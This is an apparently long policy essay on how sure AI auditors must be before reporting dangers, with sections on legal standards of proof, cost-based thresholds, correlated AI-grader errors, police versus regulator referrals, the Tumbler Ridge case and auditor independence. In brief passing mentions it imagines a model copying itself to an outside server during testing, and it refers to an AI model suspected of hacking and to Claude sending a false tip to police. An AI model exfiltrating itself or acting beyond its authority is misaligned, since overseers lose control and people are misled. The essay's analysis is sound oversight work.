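The more evidence a reporting duty requires, the fewer mistaken reports it will produce and the more real dangers will go unreported. Its drafters therefore have to decide how sure an auditor must be before the duty applies. Lawyers have standard phrases for degrees of certainty, and decision theory has a formula for calculating the right degree from the harm each kind of error does. For AI audits, the formula often justifies a report at a much lower probability than the legal phrases suggest.

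### The legal standards

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker should be in a conclusion before acting on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) explains that US courts generally demand less proof for smaller intrusions. A police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to pat down someone's outer clothing for a weapon, but needs stronger grounds, called probable cause, to make an arrest.

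*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, turned the phrases into percentages.

| Standard | What it requires | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts and reasonable inferences from them; a hunch is not enough | 42% |
| Reasonable belief | Facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the conclusion | Not in the survey; 50% for probable cause, which is similar |
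| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A conclusion that is highly probable | 73% |

The judges disagreed widely about reasonable suspicion. The standard deviation was 22.5 percentage points, so if the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the judges put it below 20% or above 65%. They agreed much more closely about "more likely than not", where the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

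People who have to report child abuse disagree just as much. *Reasonable suspicion*, a 2005 study, asked 1,249 Pennsylvania paediatricians how likely abuse must be before a doctor reasonably suspects it. About a third gave a figure between 10% and 35%, while 15% required at least 75%. Most were also inconsistent. Many required a probability of 50% to 60%, but would also reasonably suspect abuse if it were only the fourth or fifth most likely explanation, which cannot be that probable. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) found that specialists disagree widely too.

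The wording may still have some effect. *Statutory threshold wording is associated with child maltreatment reporting* (2023) compared US states and territories over eight years. Where the law referred to suspicion instead of belief, the odds of a report were 13% higher and the odds that investigators confirmed it were 8% lower. The same study found that reports were slightly more likely to be confirmed where every adult must report, but Ho, Gross and Bettencourt found that reports of physical abuse were less likely to be confirmed there. Comparing states is therefore not a very reliable way to measure small effects.

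Numbers convey a standard of proof better than phrases do. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors, found that raising the standard made verdicts for plaintiffs rarer only when the instructions gave it as a probability. Many judges dislike putting numbers on proof, but a regulator could at least publish a percentage beside the verbal definition in its guidance to auditors.

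### The wording in AI laws

California's duty to report starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. CounselStack's copy of the statute doesn't specify a degree of belief, but *New York's RAISE Act* (Burgher Gray, 2026) interprets the duty as requiring actual knowledge. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) contrasts California's trigger with New York's "reasonable belief" standard.

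In New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report applies once the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This wording is better because a developer cannot delay its report by declining to draw an obvious conclusion from facts it already has.

However, all three use "discovers" for their most urgent duty, the 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer might therefore need more certainty to report a threat to life than to report a lesser incident. A court could avoid this odd result by giving the two phrases the same meaning, but lawmakers could simply use "reasonable belief" in both places.

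The FRONTIER Act's duties for auditors apply when an IVO "determines" that something is wrong, but the bill doesn't specify how confident the IVO must be. If two IVOs both think a safeguard has a 60% chance of being broken, one could properly decide that 60% is enough while the other keeps testing until it is 95% sure.

The bill is equally vague about how much evidence the government needs for its decisions. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional emergency order after a "preliminary determination" and a final one after a written "finding". At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate evidence* (2024), which covers federal grants, defines it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If a hearing officer borrowed that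 definition, the Secretary could suspend a model on evidence no stronger than that which requires a developer to file a confidential incident report.

### A rule based on costs

Suppose an auditor has a worrying test result and must either report it or stay silent. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a mistaken report, and L the cost of a missed one. If the auditor reports, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C, because the report does damage only if there is no danger. If the auditor stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × L. Reporting is the better choice when

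*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × C,

which rearranges to

*p* > C / (C + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms. If a missed report does twenty times as much harm as a mistaken one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If they do equal harm, it is 50%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may not be ill. Pauker and Kassirer developed it for medicine in the 1970s and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the threshold as the loss from treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of treating a sick one. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain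 of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

For an AI audit, L is the harm that a report would be expected to prevent if the danger is real, not the cost of the worst imaginable disaster. Suppose a broken filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster before somebody repairs it, and a report would halve that chance. L is then $50 million, or less if the developer is likely to repair the filter just as quickly without a report.

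Likewise, *p* is the probability that the filter is broken and protects something dangerous. An auditor can be 95% sure of such a gap even if it will probably never hurt anyone. L already includes the low chance of harm, so *p* does not.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of audited systems are dangerous, and the auditor's test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 10,000 systems, 200 are dangerous, and 160 of those fail the test. Of the 9,800 safe systems, 980 also fail. The auditor then retests every system that failed, using a second, independent test with the same accuracy. "Independent" here means that a safe system that failed the first test is no more likely than any other safe system to fail the second.

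| Result so far | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first test | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Failed the first, passed the second | 32 | 882 | 3.5% |
| Failed both | 128 | 98 | 57% |

If L is twenty times C, the threshold is about 5%, so a single failure justifies a report. If L equals C, the threshold is 50%. A report then needs two failures, so the auditor should run the second test before reporting, provided that it takes little time and money.

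A second test is worth running only if its result could change the decision, as a National Academies guide points out for medical tests. If L were 200 times C, the threshold would be about 0.5%. A system that failed the first test and passed the second would still be above it, so the second test would not change whether the auditor should report, though it might help the developer find the fault.

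A more accurate first test can make a second one unnecessary. If specificity were 99% instead of 90%, only 98 safe systems would fail the first test, and one failure would mean a 62% chance that the system was dangerous. The size of the failure also matters. A filter that lets through 60 of 100 dangerous requests is stronger evidence of danger than one that lets through 6 when the limit is 5, although both count as a "fail". Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that reducing graded medical results to positive or negative can make further testing look less worthwhile than it is. Auditors should therefore report the measured failure rate as well as the verdict.

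### When both tests share a flaw

The jump from 14% to 57% depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that half of the 980 false alarms came from an AI grader that mistakes vague answers for dangerous ones, and the second test uses the same grader. Those 490 safe systems will fail again, and one in ten of the other 490 will fail by chance, for a total of 539. If 128 dangerous systems fail both tests, as before, a system that has failed twice has only a 19% chance of being dangerous. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 14%, however many times the auditor runs it.

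AI graders share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI models as judges and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches a standard approximation, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

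Buying a better grader, or one from another company, may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate leading models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlated errors among accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both tended to make errors on the same cases.

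In medical screening, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following an initial positive with a different test, because repeating the same test under the same conditions may not be a truly independent check. Even different tests can share a weakness. *Latent Class Analysis* explains that a healthy patient may have some other condition that triggers two tests because they rely on a similar biological principle.

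For an AI audit, a good second test would be for a human expert to read the answers that the automated grader marked as dangerous, or for another team to rebuild the test from scratch. The misconfigured router in the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test affected the starting conditions for both models, and repeating the test on the same network would not have revealed it.

Shared flaws also make clean results less reassuring. If two tests tend to agree, the second is less likely to catch a danger that the first missed, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. A second pass from the same grader may therefore add little evidence of safety.

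### When there is no time for a second test

If L is twenty times C, one failure is enough to justify a report, but a quick second test might still prevent a mistake. Whether to wait for it depends on how much harm the delay would allow.

If auditors immediately report all 1,140 systems that failed the first test, they make 980 mistaken reports, for a loss of 980C. If they retest first and report only the systems that fail again, they make 98 mistaken reports but miss 32 dangerous systems. Each miss counts as 20C, so the total loss is 98C + 640C, or 738C. Retesting would therefore be better if it took no time and cost nothing.

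Suppose the delay wastes some share *d* of the benefit of reporting the 128 dangerous systems that fail both tests. This adds 128 × 20C × *d*, or 2,560C × *d*, to the loss from retesting. Retesting loses its advantage of 242C once *d* is above about 9%. If the preventable harm is spread evenly over the next 20 weeks, for example, 10% of it occurs during a two-week retest, so the auditor should report before retesting. The testers in the earlier example spent two weeks checking the broken filter.

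Pauker and Kassirer's method turns this tradeoff into two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. With the invented figures and a free, instant test, an AI auditor would do nothing below a probability of 0.6%, test between 0.6% and 18%, and report without further testing above 18%. Böttcher and Felder show that the middle range shrinks when the test becomes more costly or harmful. Delay is one of the harms in an AI audit.

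An auditor can also report first and retest afterwards. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly both let developers amend an incident report when they learn more. A similar right for auditors would reduce the harm from a mistaken report, because the auditor could correct it before officials had done much with it.

### Why a notice and an order need different evidence

How much harm a mistake does depends on the action taken. A mistaken confidential notice takes up some of the officials' and the developer's time, while a mistaken public order may take a product away from millions of people and damage the company's reputation. The same finding can therefore justify a notice but not an order.

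The table uses invented costs and sets L at 100 for every action.

| Action | C | Threshold | One failed test (14%) | Two independent failures (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice to the regulator | 5 | 5% | Enough | Enough |
| Order to repair the safeguard by a fixed date | 25 | 20% | Not enough | Enough |
| Public suspension for all users | 150 | 60% | Not enough | Not quite enough |

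In practice L would also vary. If a notice leads the developer to repair the filter within days, a suspension prevents only the harm that would have occurred during those days, so L is smaller for the suspension and its threshold is even higher. For a model still in testing, C is small, so the threshold for a pause is lower.

Illinois already sets a somewhat higher standard for employees who report a danger to the state, where the consequences are larger, than for those who report it internally. Employees can use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. To be protected when disclosing the same danger to the state, they need "reasonable cause to believe" it exists.

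The FRONTIER Act distinguishes provisional from final emergency orders mainly by how long they last and the procedure they require. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The short limit on a provisional order reduces the harm a mistake can do, so it is reasonable to act on less evidence. But the bill would not require the Secretary to be any surer of the danger before making the order final.

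Congress could allow a final order only when the danger is more likely than not. That would suit most cases but would be too strict for the gravest ones. If missing a danger would do ten times as much harm as a mistaken suspension, a suspension is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 9%. A better rule would make the Secretary state in the written finding how probable the danger is and how much harm the Secretary assumes each kind of error would do. The developer could then challenge those figures.

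### If the possible harm is enormous

A critic could object that the formula is useless for catastrophes. If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million, and auditors would have to report almost everything. In the worked example, even a system that passed its first test has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, far above that threshold.

L is an expected harm, which is much smaller than the worst case. C also grows with L, because officials have limited attention. Suppose each mistaken report creates a 5% chance that officials overlook a real danger of the same size elsewhere. C then includes 5% of L, so the threshold cannot fall below 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%, however large L becomes.

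In the worked example, officials can investigate only 200 of the reported systems, chosen at random. They will find about 28 dangerous ones if auditors report every system that fails a test, and about 113 if auditors report only systems that fail two independent tests.

This limit matters most for emergency referrals. Ranked routine notices about a few developers are unlikely to overwhelm anyone, so the threshold for sending them can be low.

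### If nobody knows the probabilities

The figures in the worked example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. But an auditor often only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. With the same test accuracy and L at twenty times C, a single failure justifies a report whenever more than about 0.6% of audited systems are dangerous, so the decision is the same whether the true share is 2% or 10%. If L equals C, the share must be above 11% to justify a report.

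Auditors can treat shared flaws in the same way. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends trying low, moderate and high correlations when no data are available. In the example, two failures mean a 57% chance of danger if the tests are independent, 19% if half the false alarms have a shared cause, and 14% if the second test always gives the same result as the first. All three figures are above 5%, so the auditor should send the notice. Only the first is above 50%, so a more drastic step would require evidence that the tests were independent.

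L and C are harder to estimate than the probabilities, since reasonable values of L could differ by a factor of a hundred. Weighing L against C also involves a political choice about how much disruption the public should accept to avoid a rare disaster. Lawmakers or the regulator should therefore set the ratio of L to C for each type of finding, and auditors should judge only the evidence.

### If auditors shade their estimates

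An auditor who must report at 5% confidence can avoid reporting by writing down 4%. The auditor has a financial reason to do this, because the developer pays it and may not hire it again after a report. Price and Kehn (2022), in *Potential Reporters of Suspected Child Maltreatment*, found in experiments that people deciding whether to report abuse respond to the likely consequences of a report as well as to the evidence.

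But the FRONTIER Act would also give an IVO good reason to report weak suspicions with a long list of corrections. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. The bill lists no equivalent ground for revoking the licence of an IVO that repeatedly raises false alarms.

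An auditor might understate one danger to please a client and overstate another to protect its licence, and these two pressures will not reliably cancel out. The regulator can limit both by requiring the underlying facts with every estimate: how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded, who graded the answers and what else could explain the result. An official who sees that a method worked in 18 of 20 attempts doesn't have to accept the auditor's estimate of 4%.

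The regulator could also check whether auditors' estimates are accurate over time. Roughly one in five of the findings they rate at about 20% should prove to be real dangers. A single IVO would produce too few findings for a reliable check, so the regulator would have to add results from trials with deliberately planted faults.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

With a fixed trigger, the auditor does not need to make this estimate. The law or the regulator names a result, and the auditor must report whenever it occurs. The EU, for example, requires certifiers to report any certificate they refuse, whatever the reason. Under the British rule for lifting equipment, by contrast, the duty to report depends on the examiner's opinion of the danger.

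The details of a fixed trigger determine how often it is wrong. Suppose testers try 20 times to get past a filter, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as dangerous. The table compares three triggers, assuming the errors are independent.

| Trigger | Chance that a sound filter sets it off | Chance that a broken filter sets it off, if the grader marks 30% of its answers as dangerous |
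|---|---|---|
| At least 1 dangerous answer in 20 | 64% | Over 99% |
| At least 3 in 20 | 8% | 96% |
| At least 5 in 20 | 0.3% | 76% |

Three in 20 would be a sensible trigger for a confidential notice, because it misses few broken filters and a mistaken notice does little harm. Five in 20 would be better for a public measure. A human expert should still read the answers before the auditor sends either kind of report, since this takes only hours and removes many of the grader's mistakes.

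The main advantage of a fixed trigger is that two auditors with the same result will do the same thing, unlike the paediatricians who could not agree on what reasonable suspicion means. An auditor can also tell an unhappy client that the law required the report. But a developer that knows the trigger can train its filter to pass that test, and no list will include a danger that nobody has thought of. A model might pass all 20 attempts and then copy itself to an outside server during an unrelated exercise.

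An AI law should therefore set a minimum list of results that auditors must always report, and require them to judge whether other problems need reporting. An auditor who finds a listed result should have to send a confidential notice even if they think the danger is small, though they could explain why in the notice. For anything else worrying, the auditor should have to report it once the facts support a reasonable belief that a serious safeguard has failed or that a dangerous capability is unprotected.

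This wording avoids the mismatch between the legal phrases and the formula. Judges put even reasonable suspicion at about 42% on average, so an auditor who had to suspect an actual catastrophe would almost never report when its probability was 5% or 14%. If the auditor needs only a reasonable belief that a safeguard failed, they can be quite sure of the failure but unsure how much danger it creates. The food certifier's duty to report a dangerous condition works the same way.

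## When the police should be told

A notice that a safeguard has failed should normally go to a regulator, because police could do little with it. Police become useful when somebody is in immediate danger or may have committed a crime.

### What each authority can do

A regulator's staff can rerun an auditor's test, demand the developer's records and order a repair. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order restrictions on a model for particular users, purposes or means of access. The order would have to describe any correction that could remove the danger. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Few police forces have anyone who could judge whether such an order is necessary.

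Police can get to a threatened school within minutes, search a suspect's home with a warrant and make an arrest. A regulator has no such powers over someone who uses a model to plan an attack, because the regulator's authority covers the developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill separates these roles. Federal bodies could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order, so the FBI could not shut one down for that reason. It could still investigate a theft or arrest a suspect. The bill's only criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, would be for wilfully defying the order.

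### The 24-hour rules

California, New York and Illinois require a 24-hour warning about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the warning does not have to go to the police. In California it can go to any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and is appropriate to the incident, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. New York and Illinois use similar wording. A developer could therefore call the police about a planned bombing and a health department about a released pathogen.

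The FRONTIER Act has the same 24-hour limit, but the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill is unclear about whether the developer must also tell the regulator, because its 72-hour duty to report to the Under Secretary applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. Read literally, the bill might send the most urgent incidents only to the police, although the Under Secretary's staff would be better able to work out what the model had done. Congress could easily fix this by requiring both reports.

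These rules apply only after a critical safety incident has occurred, so a failed audit alone does not trigger them, and neither does the broken filter in the earlier example. The duty also falls only on the developer. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce, but not the police.

An audit can still lead to a 24-hour report if it uncovers an incident. Suppose an auditor checking access records finds that someone has copied a model's weights and threatened to use them to attack a hospital's computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the unauthorised copying is itself an incident, so once the auditor tells the developer, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police.

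These rules would rarely cover a user who plans to kill a few people. Such an attack is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and it usually involves no stolen weights, loss of control or deception by the model.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The case shows how a company applied its own threshold for calling the police, although it concerned a user's conduct rather than an audit.

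OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 and staff then reviewed it, according to a letter to Canadian ministers from the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that the shooter had asked about mass-killing scenarios at a famous shopping mall, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

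OpenAI confirmed that its staff considered referring the case to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account of the case, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

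OpenAI's test was whether there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). O'Leary wrote that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning. Even if they had, OpenAI's published policy said only that it "may refer" such a case. Canadian privacy law also allowed, but did not require, companies to tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm (Global News, *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*).

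### What the case shows about thresholds

The word "imminent" causes the same problem here as in the FRONTIER Act. Staff who read a user's messages can sometimes tell that a threat is serious, but they can seldom tell when the user will act. Police are better able to find out, because they can check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anybody before.

Banning an account also removes much less of the danger than repairing a filter does. The user is as dangerous as before, and the company may lose track of them. Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. When a user seems to be planning violence, nothing the developer can do on its own would make it safe to wait. The threshold for a referral should therefore depend more on how credible and serious the threat is than on its timing.

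Deciding how much evidence to require is harder. The public does not know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so OpenAI's decision may be less obviously wrong than the attack makes it look. Suppose one in 1,000 such users would go on to attack and a referral would prevent half of the attacks. Police would have to handle 2,000 referrals to prevent one attack. That would be well worth it if most referrals needed only a quick check of police records, but much harder to justify if each one sent armed officers to somebody's home. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, also warns against assuming that a report would certainly have prevented the shooting.

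### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for the possibility that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

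O'Leary dated the work with experts to several months before her 26 February letter, so OpenAI may have changed its test before the shooting. If it did, applying the new test to accounts it had already banned might have identified Van Rootselaar in time. An organisation that lowers its threshold should recheck its recent decisions. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases and is now in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The office of Canada's AI minister said it was too early to call these steps sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

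Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, has been before Parliament since June but is not yet law. If a user expressed an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It would not require the company to tell the police.

Canada's Bill C-34 would require each company to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying police about a risk of death or serious bodily harm, along with the number and circumstances of its notifications. The company would also publish a version without the circumstances. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* contrasts this reporting requirement with a duty to act. The words "if any" suggest that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. The bill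 would let the government require further measures for these situations by regulation, which might include a duty to notify police.

In November, a House of Commons committee was hearing witnesses on the bill, which must still pass both chambers (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca expected changes to the text (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

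British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, also asked the federal government to make it easier to hold AI companies criminally responsible. Her party has since lost power, and in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) she urged the incoming premier to continue both efforts.

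The investigations also show that a company may respond differently to police and to a regulator. The RCMP said in September that every company had complied with its requests for information about the attack. But OpenAI has asked a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The police and the commissioner may have asked for different material, but it would be wise to write an AI regulator's right to documents into law before an emergency.

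### Four situations

For an auditor, the right authority depends mainly on whether somebody is in danger now and whether there may have been a crime.

| Situation | Police | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people are in danger now | Immediately | Soon afterwards, if the model or its safeguards played a part |
| An outsider may have committed a crime, such as stealing a model | Immediately | Immediately |
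| The developer may have committed a crime, such as falsifying safety evidence | Usually after the regulator has looked at it | First, unless someone may destroy the evidence |
| A model has a dangerous capability, but there is no crime and no victim | No | Yes |

**People in danger now.** An auditor may read users' conversations to check whether a developer's monitoring works. If a conversation reveals a plan to attack a particular school, the auditor should call the police before writing to the regulator and without waiting for the developer's lawyers. A 24-hour limit is far too long for such a case. The law should place this duty on auditors as well as developers, whether or not the event counts as a critical safety incident.

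**A crime by an outsider.** If someone steals a model's weights, police can look for the thief while the regulator works out what the thief could do with the model and warns likely targets. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft to the police only if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement is too narrow, because a thief can copy the weights to other computers long before anyone is in danger. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but some might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

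Telling the regulator also helps if the suspected criminal turns out to be an AI model. This happened after Hugging Face called the FBI, and a regulator could have asked the leading developers whether any of them was running hacking tests that week.

**A crime by the developer.** Suppose an auditor finds that 40 failed tests are missing from the results a developer submitted. Staff may have hidden them, or a software fault may have dropped them. The regulator should normally see the evidence first, because its experts can compare the results with the original logs and order a new assessment. If the omission looks deliberate, the regulator can pass a much stronger case to prosecutors. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information about something important is already a crime in the United States.

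The exception is when the auditor has reason to think staff will destroy evidence. The developer also receives an IVO's supplemental report, so filing one would alert the people under suspicion. The IVO should first use its power to refer certain violations to the Attorney General, which it can do without telling the developer.

Most serious audit failures, including the broken filter, will reveal a capability but no crime or victim, so police would have nobody to arrest or protect. But the auditor should ask the developer to search its records for anyone who has already used the gap. If a user has obtained instructions for making a weapon, the police should be told about that user while the regulator deals with the filter.

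### Objections to involving the police

Engineers may stop recording safety problems if they think the police will read what they write. This is a good reason to keep ordinary audit findings with the regulator, as the division above does. The concern is weaker for thefts and immediate threats, because reporting them to the police doesn't accuse the engineers of anything.

The concern would become more serious if Canada widened its criminal law. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told CityNews that a reform could cover recklessness, wilful blindness or "knowledge that the AI program was capable of committing the offence". An audit report that describes a dangerous capability would be strong evidence of such knowledge, so developers might ask for vaguer audits. Liability for wilful blindness would counter that incentive, because a company that avoided testing could also face charges. It would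 be safer to punish companies for hiding or ignoring a danger than for knowing about it, since audits are supposed to find dangers.

Police lack technical expertise, but they don't need to understand a language model to protect a school. They need to know who is in danger, where, what the evidence is and whom to call with questions. Developers and auditors should agree on a police contact in advance, because a real warning sent through a public form could be marked as spam, as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was. OpenAI promised to set up such a contact in Canada only after ministers asked.

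The privacy objection is the strongest, but it applies mainly to reports about users. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations, and he expects the same standards to apply to emails and almost everything else people write online. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, says in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that AI companies already hold large amounts of highly sensitive personal information, and that compulsory sharing with police would add to existing worries about surveillance. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies facing fines of up to 3% of global revenue would monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police, much as banks file too many reports when the fines for missing one are high.

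An audit finding usually describes a model, not a person, so reporting it to a regulator raises few of these problems. For users' conversations, Geist would rely on greater transparency about companies' policies instead of compulsory reports. Transparency would let outsiders criticise a bad threshold, but OpenAI could have published its old test in full and still not referred the account. A better compromise would give companies a narrow duty to report credible threats to people's lives and require each company to publish how often it does so. The company should send only the messages that show the threat, and police should need a court order to get the rest of the user's history.

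## How a reporting duty changes what developers and auditors do

A duty to report can change how people behave long before anyone has a finding to send. Critics can argue that it would leave officials knowing less than they do now, because companies and auditors would adapt to it in four ways:

- developers would run fewer tests, so that they had less to report;
- they would show auditors less;
- they would hire auditors known to be lenient;
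- auditors would soften their findings to keep their clients.

Even if all four predictions are right, the duty makes people less safe only if these losses outweigh what the reports achieve. Suppose there are 10 serious failures a year and that, without a duty, auditors find them all and developers promptly repair eight, leaving two. If a duty made developers repair everything auditors found, but auditors then found only seven, three failures would remain. If auditors still found nine, only one would remain.

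### What happened with pollution auditors

The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

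But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
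- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

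These results strongly support the predictions about lenient auditors and softened findings. The critics are also partly right to blame the reporting duty, since a plant has more reason to want a false report if the regulator will read it. But the regulator received the reports under both systems, so it could keep the duty and still get rid of most false passes by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

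Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave AI auditors dependent on the developer for their next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

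The Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy for AI because there are so few developers. If IVOs sent the Under Secretary of Commerce 20 regular reports a year, repeating a fifth of the assessments would add four. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order assessments to check earlier findings. Random assignment would probably need a change to the bill, which requires each developer to retain an IVO. Developers would also have to keep a copy of the model version the IVO tested, so that a second team could test it too.

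Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be harder. A plant's emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, but two competent AI auditors may honestly disagree about a safeguard. A bonus for agreeing with the checker could also discourage an auditor from reporting something unusual. The researchers tested all four changes together, so nobody knows which ones a regulator could leave out.

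### Whether developers would test less or hide more

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether companies avoid stricter audits. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit report, compared with 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that stricter audits discouraged plants from submitting reports, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

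However, these audits were compulsory. Plants that did not submit one risked being closed and losing their water and electricity, but around three in ten still didn't. Some of those plants had already closed or said the rule did not apply to them, and others took the risk. The figures are therefore weak evidence about tests that a company is free not to run.

The critics' prediction is plausible for voluntary tests but hard to check, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer decided not to run. The best response is to make the important tests compulsory. Section 10A, the reporting rule for company auditors, does this by requiring every audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk, but against thresholds they choose themselves.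 The Under Secretary could list specific tests in the minimum requirements for IVOs' assessments. A developer that tested less would then learn of its failures from the IVO instead.

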